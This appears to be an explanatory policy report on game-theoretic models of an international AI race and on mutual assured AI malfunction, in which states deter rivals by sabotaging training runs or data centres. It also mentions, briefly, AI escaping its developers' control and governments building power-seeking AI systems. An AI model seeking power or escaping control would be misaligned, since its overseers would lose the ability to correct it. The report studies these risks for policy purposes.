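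Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they don't measure how high governments think that cost, C, is. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that states have not necessarily crossed the threshold, and that current investment and rhetoric suggest they still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

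### The suicide region

One might expect a large enough danger to stop any race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this is wrong once a race is under way. Two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed first (the leader) gains a prize worth V and the other (the follower) gets nothing. If it goes wrong, each suffers damage D. Their expected payoffs are

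Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The damage term D is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the two are compared. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between these two values is the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A larger D widens this region.

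Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the prize is worth 10. The leader's expected payoff is then −13 and the follower's is −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a state that is sure its rival will deploy would rather lead than follow.

A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds. The table compares the two cases with I = 1 and π = 0.8.

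| Damage D | Smallest prize that justifies a nuclear strike | Smallest prize that justifies deploying AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 26.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 251.25 | 1.25 |

The difference comes from what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case, the model assumes that waiting keeps the peace and has a payoff of 0. The state risks D only by attacking, so a larger D is a reason not to attack. In the AI case, the model assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and is as likely as the state to cause a catastrophe. The state faces the same risk of D whether or not it waits, so a larger D gives it no reason to wait.

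The paper presents this as a disagreement with the RAND model, in which a high enough cost of catastrophe makes restraint stable. But in both models, when a state's rival is racing, that cost is the same whether or not the state joins in, so it doesn't affect the comparison between m and s. The cost does matter in the comparison between t and r, where the rival holds back. RAND's model includes that comparison, but the suicide region model leaves it out by making the rival's acceleration the default.

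Sharing the prize can close the suicide region. If the follower receives a share S of the prize, the smallest prize that justifies deployment becomes I/((1 − 2S)π), which rises without limit as S approaches one half. In the example with D = 100, a share of about 49% would delay deployment until it benefited the two states taken together. But a winner with a DSA would have to choose to keep its promise to share.

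The paper also suggests making the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. This penalty falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel out. To align the two states' interests, the collateral would have to equal 2D, which the paper concedes would be impossible for a global catastrophe.

### Does waiting really make no difference?

The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that, when one state waits, the other deploys with probability f. The follower's expected payoff becomes −f(1 − π)D, and the smallest prize that justifies deployment becomes

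(I + (1 − f)(1 − π)D) / π

This is the paper's AI threshold when f = 1 and the nuclear threshold when f = 0. The table again uses I = 1 and π = 0.8.

| Chance the rival deploys anyway, f | Smallest prize if D = 100 | Smallest prize if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

If D is 1,000, even a one-in-ten chance that waiting would prevent deployment makes the required prize 21 times larger. The result that danger doesn't matter is therefore fragile. The paper predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the players' estimates of D. But if f is below 1, a higher estimate of D gives them a reason to wait.

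Fear of domination, by contrast, makes a state more willing to deploy. In the paper's model, the follower gets 0 when the leader's AGI is safe, the same as if nobody had deployed, although the follower is described as losing its sovereignty. If domination lowers that payoff to −K, the smallest prize worth deploying for falls by fK. With f at 90%, D at 100 and K at 5, it falls from 3.75 to below zero, so the state would deploy even for a worthless prize.

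The nuclear comparison depends on beliefs about the rival too. A government that was certain its enemy was about to attack would also face disaster whether it waited or not, so it might strike first. The contrast therefore depends mainly on whether the rival will hold back, rather than on whether the race involves nuclear weapons or AI.

Waiting also matters if the two projects differ in safety. The paper considers a state that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The smallest worthwhile prize is then

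(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If D is 100 and the state puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the result is negative. The state races to protect everyone from the rival, and a greater danger makes it more eager to race. If it thought the rival was safer, with the percentages reversed, it would need a prize of 8 instead of about 1.3. The paper suggests that AI developers usually believe they are safer than their rivals, and cites company leaders who have justified racing that way. If both sides believe this, at least one is mistaken, and more concern about catastrophe could speed up the race.

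### The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that people who call for racing are using the wrong game to describe it. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds ASI. If one or both build it, the first to finish wins unless it loses control of the ASI, which has probability q. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and loss of control is worth −D to both sides. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below W/(W + D) and a stag hunt when q is above it.

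If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the crossover is at 10%. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, have both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% or more. On such estimates, a pause would in principle need no enforcement, because neither side would want to build ASI if it were sure the other would not.

The essay responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who argues that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because making it and "firing" it are the same act. If one side builds it in secret and keeps it under control, the other can't retaliate, so mutual deterrence fails. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

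The 50% figure is right only if catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good, which seems implausible when the catastrophe is human extinction. Ash's point about retaliation is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the game. Above the crossover, a state would hold back even if nobody could retaliate, because its own AI might destroy it. Below the crossover, a state holds back only under threat of retaliation, which it could escape by winning in secret.

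Secrecy is also a problem above the crossover, because a state in a stag hunt wants to race if its rival is racing. In the essay's model, a state should pause only if it is at least (1 − q)W/(qD) confident that its rival is pausing too. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is 63% when q is 15%, and 26% when q is 30%. At the crossover of 10%, the state would have to be certain. The essay accepts that assurance is the hard part, and this calculation suggests it is hardest when the danger only just justifies a pause.

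A state could also change the game by making progress on safety. If its scientists convinced it that they could control ASI, its estimate of q might drop below the crossover, and it would then want to break out. Its rival might not know this. A pause that rests only on each side's fear of its own AI is therefore least reliable when one side thinks it has learned to control ASI.

### When the Chicken-based models apply

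The Deterrence Game and the Winding-Down Game describe an AI race only if both sides believe that mutual racing is the worst outcome, even worse than stopping while the rival goes on to win. Each side must also be tempted to race if the other holds back. In the worked model, these conditions hold only if a second racer adds substantial danger, defeat is bearable, and the risk falls in a fairly narrow middle range.

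Many leaders may find defeat unbearable. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than nuclear war. In the worked model, if losing is as bad as catastrophe, a state never gains by giving way to a racing rival, however high the risk.

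Mutual racing could also become the worst outcome by leading to war. Rendall and colleagues think a race could encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and make them fear a sudden shift in power. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but think either might risk nuclear war if the other seemed about to gain a DSA. If mutual racing makes war much more likely, it could be worse than losing the race, even if the AI itself is safe.

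The choice of game changes what deterrence requires. Suppose one side responds to the other's breakout by accelerating too, before AGI arrives. In the RAND example, the probability of this retaliation must be at least 58% to deter a breakout with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and at least 26% with the Chicken payoffs. But the threat is credible by itself only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the retaliator gets a payoff of 50 by accelerating and 26 by giving way. In Chicken, the retaliator does better by giving way, because accelerating gets it only 20 instead of 26.

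There is little evidence that both governments hold the beliefs Chicken requires. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence (ASI) as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether ASI would be under control, and that China does not clearly seem to be racing towards ASI.

If only one side sees mutual racing as the worst outcome, the other can exploit its fear. In the worked example where winning is worth 25 and losing −5, suppose A puts the risk from each project at 10% and B puts it at 16%. A would race whatever B did, but B would rather stop than race alongside A. If A knows B's estimate, it can race and expect B not to.

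## Could states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

A state that fears a mutual race too much to join one can try to disable its rival's project rather than give way. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made this option the basis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively pursues dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

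### How the proposal works

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's ASI would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. With control, the rival could dominate the state, and without it, the ASI could cause a catastrophe. Learning that the rival's engineers are careful would relieve only the fear of catastrophe, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act before the project is finished, while they still can.

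The mildest possible responses are espionage and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a model). A state could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical strikes, which the proposal treats as a last resort.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep the standoff stable. States would declare their escalation ladders in advance, so a rival would not mistake a limited attack on a computer system for the start of a war. They would build data centres away from cities, so a strike would kill fewer people. They would also let one another see enough of their AI projects to avoid attacks based on false suspicions.

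The proposal combines a prediction that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, with a recommendation that states strengthen it. A government could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, and try to protect its data centres from the sabotage it expects. It could also think such attacks are unlikely and wish the threat were more serious.

The prediction seems only partly established. How easily someone could sabotage a data centre is an engineering question, but deterrence depends on what leaders believe. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, each side must already think that pressing ahead would bring sabotage or military escalation. It will probably think so only if it believes its rival sees advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to a decisive strategic advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the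 more cautious claim that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default.

### Sabotage as a move in the winding-down game

In the terms of the earlier models, a state preempts by trying to build ASI alone, and its rival retaliates by sabotaging that attempt. The two states wind down if they then return to joint restraint, perhaps through a negotiated slowdown. Hendrycks and colleagues do not use the Winding-Down Game, so this translation and the calculations below go beyond their argument.

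Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model for AI sabotage because sabotage works more by prevention than by punishment. A nuclear counterattack punishes the aggressor but cannot undo the first attack. Successful sabotage denies the aggressor what it was trying to gain, but may do it little other harm. Sabotage also has to happen before the breakout is complete.

Suppose A is trying to break out and B's sabotage always works, carries no risk of war, and takes away only A's new advantage. With the Chicken payoffs, A gets 1 if B doesn't act and 0.6, its payoff under restraint, if B does. A therefore loses nothing by trying. This matches the Winding-Down Game with w = 1, where even certain retaliation only leaves A indifferent.

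B, however, has a good reason to sabotage A's project, because it gets 0.6 by doing so, 0.3 by giving way and 0 from a collision. A threat to prevent something is easier to believe than a threat to punish it, but the target has less to fear from it.

The danger of war can supply the missing punishment. Suppose that sabotage leads to war with probability g, and that war is worth 0 to both sides. If there is no war, the sabotage works with probability s and restores restraint. Otherwise it fails, and A gets 1 while B gets 0.3. If A is sure that B will respond, A holds back when

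(1 − g)(1 − 0.4s) ≤ 0.6

B prefers sabotage to giving way when

(1 − g)(0.3 + 0.3s) > 0.3

| Chance that sabotage works, s | Lowest risk of war that deters A | Highest risk of war that B will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 23% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 70% | 17% | 41% |
| 90% | 6% | 47% |

When sabotage works 70% of the time, B's threat is both believable and strong enough to deter A if the risk of war is between 17% and 41%. When sabotage works less than 40% of the time, no level of risk meets both conditions, because B would back away from any risk large enough to deter A.

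Measures that make sabotage safer can therefore weaken deterrence. Suppose that moving data centres away from cities cut the risk of war from 20% to 10%, and that sabotage still worked 70% of the time. B would be more willing to attack, but A would find it worthwhile to break out. Actual attacks, rather than the fear of them, would then restrain the race. Destroying expensive equipment could restore deterrence without a risk of war, but with these payoffs each successful attack would have to reduce A's payoff by about 0.17 on top of its lost advantage.

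The result also depends on how bad each side expects defeat and war to be. If B expects a rival with ASI to dominate it completely, giving way might be worth 0 to B, the same as war. B would then accept any risk of war short of certainty, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues mean when they say that survival is at stake. If war had an even chance of leading to a wind-down, it would be worth 0.3 instead of 0. With sabotage working 70% of the time, deterring A would then take a 29% risk of war, up from 17%.

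### Would China act, and would the United States back down?

Whether MAIM could work in practice depends on how particular governments would behave. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the case where the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage. Delaney breaks the MAIM prediction for this case into three premises and estimates the probability of each.

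1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops ASI (about 70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Near-total disempowerment means that the Chinese Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. The main reason to expect China to fear this is that automated AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. China would be no safer if the Americans lost control of their artificial superintelligence. Delaney also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, and thinks a transition lasting months or years would give China time to react.

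The main reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons may protect China even from a far more advanced rival. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable. A defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep command systems off outside networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Delaney similarly thinks dozens of warheads might survive even an ingenious attempt to disable them.

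Chinese leaders might also not believe in ASI until late. Delaney notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. A 70% chance that China will come to fear disempowerment therefore seems to allow for a considerable change in Chinese thinking.

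If China did fear disempowerment, it would have a strong motive to act early, because it could not rely on American promises. The United States might sincerely pledge not to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it had a DSA, outside pressure could no longer make it keep that pledge. Delaney suggests that training the ASI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments could be a safeguard, but doubts that Washington would accept that constraint. Even with a DSA, though, the United States might leave China alone because an attack would bring serious losses or mean giving up trade.

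Fear of American retaliation would hold China back, especially from strikes on American soil. China might also expect to keep up by copying American models, and see no need to attack. The decision to attack is also harder because there is no clear point at which a project becomes intolerable. Delaney replies that China could start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate.

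States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will use such methods, but they are weaker evidence that governments would use them against a nuclear superpower. Germany was already at war with the Allies, neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and North Korea's arsenal was tiny compared with America's or China's.

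*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat in MAIM isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state might need to hit far fewer to delay a single project, but the objection is stronger if the aim is to hold back a whole country. Cyberattacks wouldn't require missiles, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few have had a severe effect, even in wars between states with advanced cyber forces.

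States could also become willing to attack because of a conflict that started over something else. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and that an AI race could help push a crisis there into war. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. But such attacks would come too late to serve as a warning that might prevent war.

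American leaders would have good reasons to back down. Delaney argues that the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that an outcome in which both countries remain strong would meet most American objectives. China might offer to limit its own AI development in return. The White House could also present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns, which would make it look less like surrender.

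On the other hand, officials who favoured confrontation might prevail because giving in would look weak. American leaders might dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. They might also continue the project in underground or widely dispersed data centres.

The United States could try to deter China from sabotage. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, describes three ways to avert attacks on an AGI project. A state can protect the project so that attacks seem likely to fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or offer rewards and reassurance that make peace more attractive. The threat of punishment is weakest against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish.

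A deniable attack is less likely to provoke retaliation, but the victim may not recognize it as a warning to stop racing. If American engineers thought a failed training run was an accident, they would restart it.

### How far do the three premises depend on one another?

Delaney treats the premises as largely independent and multiplies the estimates, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, to get about 25%. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because the second and third estimates are conditional. The second is the probability that China acts if it fears disempowerment, and the third is the probability that the United States backs down if China has acted.

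The third figure is hard to estimate because China would try to predict the American response before acting. Suppose that, before any attack, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down if attacked. Suppose also that China has some idea whether it would, and attacks 80% of the time if the United States would back down but only 30% of the time if it would fight. China then attacks 60% of the time overall, which matches Delaney's second figure. But the United States backs down after 80% of those attacks, not 60%, which raises the combined probability to about 34%.

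An attack could also make American leaders more determined, which would lower the figure. If both 60% estimates assumed only that China feared disempowerment, the combined probability could be anywhere from 14% to 42%, depending on how the two were related. Delaney recognises the connection, noting that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The 25% is right only if the third estimate already accounts for that connection.

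Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of such a delay on these estimates is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that the United States also gives up its attempt to build ASI alone.

Taken literally, the second premise also leaves out the case in which MAIM works best, where the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to act, though Delaney mentions this possibility separately. Such deterrence works only if the United States would rather hold back than race and risk an attack. With the Chicken payoffs, a 42% chance of a successful attack would deter the United States only if more than nine in ten such attacks led to war. If the United States valued mutual restraint at 0.8 instead of 0.6, about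 one in three would be enough. How much Americans would mind sharing the future with China may therefore matter as much as China's willingness to attack.

Limiting the calculation to two countries also leaves out Russia. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it cannot compete in AI in any other way. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove that motive.

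### Would the attacker be the state that is behind or the one ahead?

MAIM relies on the state that is behind to attack the leader. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for preventive attack. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

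The study's framework has four variables: how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study finds that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

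Import AI points out that advisers who convince leaders that AI is immensely powerful might make them more cautious, but might also make them more willing to attack. MAIM depends on the same belief, since a government that expects AGI to be a modest improvement has no reason to risk a war to stop it. It would therefore be hard to make the threat of sabotage more believable without also making preventive war more likely.

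The finding that war is unlikely doesn't settle whether MAIM would work, because there would be no attack whether deterrence succeeded or nobody was willing to carry out the threat. The finding about monopolies is a more serious problem for MAIM. Once A had broken out, it could sabotage B's project to stay ahead, and B would find it much harder to force a return to restraint.

A 2026 proposal shows how the leading state might take this role. CNAS urges the United States to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, says the CNAS report suggested military strikes and that many critics called the idea reckless. An exercise is a much smaller step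 than a strike, but a Chinese planner might still read it as evidence that the United States was considering one.

### Is deterrence better than racing?

MAIM can be dangerous and still be safer than an unrestrained race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the two and give deterrence qualified support. They argue that no state is certain to race regardless of what the others do, and that a state that starts racing makes its rivals more likely to follow. Deterrence lets a state discourage its rivals from racing without racing itself. It may also give states time to learn how to keep AI under control and to prepare society for its effects.

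They doubt that it could buy time indefinitely. Attacks on data centres do not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. As training becomes more efficient and easier to spread over many sites, a state will eventually be able to build AI more capable than today's best without a large data centre that rivals could attack.

Repeated attacks would also create a large risk of war. Suppose each round of sabotage delayed a project by six months and carried a 5% risk of war. Delaying the project by ten years through sabotage alone would take 20 rounds, with a 64% chance of at least one war. MAIM would therefore have to rely mostly on threats that nobody carried out, or last only until the two sides reached an agreement.

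MAIM would be most dangerous if only missiles could reach a rival's project. Better security might rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving a state to choose between a physical strike and doing nothing. It might then attack a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training an advanced system there. But a race could also lead to nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether MAIM or a race carries the greater risk.

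Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also unsure whether deterrence would make it easier to keep AI under control. Extra time would help researchers, but a long standoff might encourage governments to build AI systems that seek power and work against their rivals. Governments might want such systems anyway, so it is hard to say how much harm the standoff would add. They conclude that in most circumstances it is unclear whether states should pursue deterrence. They think the case for it would be stronger with good evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's DSA was imminent, and they regard international cooperation as essential either way.

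Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. If MAIM succeeded, it would prolong that period. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. He thinks a delay would be valuable even if the two sides remained suspicious of each other.

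Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make ASI safe with and without a delay, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one. Someone who thinks ASI is almost impossible to make safe without a long pause might accept a serious risk of war to get one, but not if they also think any attack is likely to lead to a nuclear winter.

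People who disagree about this would want opposite policies on data centres. Supporters of MAIM would avoid the highest level of computer security, because cyberattacks are a less dangerous way to stop a project than missiles. Supporters of an American race would protect the data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney finds more common ground in research on verification and AI safety, which would be useful in either case.

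In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster however AGI develops. They prefer this to trying to control the pace of the race. Their strategy doesn't require a threat of sabotage, but it does little to slow a project that might escape its developers' control.

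### Has any government adopted the policy?

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as of early December 2026. The leading powers' public statements about AI competition fall well short of a threat to sabotage any project that approaches ASI.

In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. China's foreign ministry responded to the same debate by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and urging all parties to work together (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). In November, a ministry spokesperson called for new rules on AI-related cyber risks under the United Nations (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

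CNAS reports that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help the two governments wind down a clash, but the instruction doesn't commit either side to limit its AI projects or to punish the other for racing.

US and Chinese experts have proposed rules for avoiding accidental conflict. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their recommendations, including a hotline for military AI incidents and a ban on autonomous AI attacks against nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also wants protections for critical infrastructure such as energy. Depending on their wording, these might rule out attacks on a data centre's power supply, one of the rungs on the MAIM ladder. Neither government has officially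 endorsed the proposals.

Governments may have unannounced plans to sabotage rivals' AI projects, since a victim that knew a cyberattack was coming could prepare for it. Secret plans could allow a state to sabotage a project, but they could not deter a rival from starting one.

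## What if a rival's progress, red lines or power to retaliate cannot be known?

The Deterrence Game and the Winding-Down Game treat p, the probability of retaliation, as a number that both sides know. A government thinking of breaking out of an AI agreement would have to guess it. Its rival would have to detect the breakout in time and choose to respond, and the response would have to work. Let d be the probability of detection, c the probability of a response to a detected breakout, and e the probability that a response succeeds. Then

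p = d × c × e

If d, c and e are each 0.7, p is only 0.34. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, deterrence requires a p of at least 0.40 even when conflict is final, so a side gains by breaking out. The table shows how high d, c and e would have to be for deterrence to hold if all three were equal.

| Game | Chance of winding down, w | Threshold for p | Value needed for each of d, c and e |
|---|---|---|---|
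| Chicken | 0 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Chicken | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

This breakdown is an addition to Brams and Kilgour's models. It may understate the threat, because a failed response can still hurt the side that broke out. In the example, p would reach 0.40 if about 39% of failed responses led to a collision. But a state planning a breakout can lower several of the probabilities at once, for instance by moving its project underground, which makes it harder both to find and to destroy.

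Critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) have questioned all three probabilities. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare it with nuclear deterrence, where each side can see an attack coming, knows who launched it, and can count on enough of its own missiles surviving and reaching their targets. They find that these conditions are mostly missing in AI sabotage.

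Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM works by prevention, not retaliation. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage would reduce the danger. A state that has prepared to attack based on its estimates has more ways to act on a mistaken estimate.

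### Progress that outsiders cannot see

After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw more intelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts this episode and argues that the first ASI is unlikely to leave an equivalent trace, and even its developers might take a while to agree on what they had built.

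Foreign governments can most easily track data centres, chips and computing power. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that these may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

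A state may know that a rival's model exists without knowing what it can do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their own next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also extend a model's abilities considerably after its main training, by training it further or giving it better tools. A foreign intelligence service has to make the same judgements from a distance. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems, so both sides might expect to win.

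Hendrycks and Khoja think concealment is harder than the critics suggest. Advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Most AI companies also have lax security, and intelligence services will spy on rival projects. These are good reasons to doubt that a state could keep a data centre secret, but weaker reasons to think its rivals could tell what happens inside a known one. A data centre that runs public chatbots may look much the same from outside as one where AI systems are designing their successors.

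One side may also be better than the other at detecting a breakout. AI Frontiers suggests that Chinese AI companies are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although they publish more of their models. Suppose c and e are 0.7 on both sides, but China would detect an American breakout 90% of the time and the United States would detect a Chinese one only 60% of the time. The United States then faces a p of 0.44 and holds back, while China faces a p of 0.29 and breaks out.

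Inspections could raise d, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state must be able to detect whatever it threatens to punish, and it may need inspections to do so. It could instead threaten to attack something unrelated until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have strong reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja envisage deterrence that starts with each state's own spying and sabotage and gradually develops into international verification. This avoids the circularity only if spying alone can support a credible threat, which the critics doubt.

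### Small steps and unclear red lines

A red line is an act that a state says will trigger its retaliation. A nuclear launch is an obvious one, but Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI development, where a state can approach ASI through many small advances. Cold War strategists faced the same problem, known as salami tactics, in Europe.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", which a state would start if a huge fleet of AI systems began to engineer the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI replies that AI's help to researchers will increase smoothly, so the recursion may have no clear beginning. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. An earlier line would leave more time to respond but would also cover ordinary products, because a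 model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too.

Small steps don't defeat deterrence if each one carries some risk of retaliation. Suppose a breakout takes ten steps, A gains nothing until the last, and each step carries an independent 5% risk. The risk over all ten is about 40%, which is just enough to deter A from starting. But if nine steps have gone unanswered, A faces only a 5% risk and has no reason to stop. If B never thinks a single step is worth a war, the risk per step is zero, however determined B is to prevent the final result.

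Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also constrain people. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would. These examples show that vague threats can coexist with restraint, but they are weaker evidence that the vagueness causes the restraint, since Russia and other rivals may have several reasons for caution.

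Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a precise red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away.

With the blended payoffs from the Threat Game, A gets 0.6 + 0.4x if it breaks out to level x and B doesn't respond. If crossing B's line leads to a collision worth 0, A's best choice depends on where it thinks the line is.

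| A's belief about B's line | A's best level | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 0.5 | Just below 0.5 | Almost 0.80 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 |

Ambiguity about B's red line keeps A from moving at all when even a small move might cross it. If A believes that everything below 0.4 is safe, it goes to 0.4. If B's line is actually at 0.3, the two end up in conflict, even though A meant to stay within the limit and B would have preferred to warn it.

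Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They want governments to start with somewhat ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks. If talks fail, a minor act of sabotage can show a state that it has gone too far. That might work if the target recognised the sabotage as a warning and the two sides still had time to stop.

### Computing that is hard to hit

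Even a state that detects a breakout and decides to respond may not be able to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival could rebuild a damaged data centre, move the work elsewhere, spread it over many sites, or put it underground.

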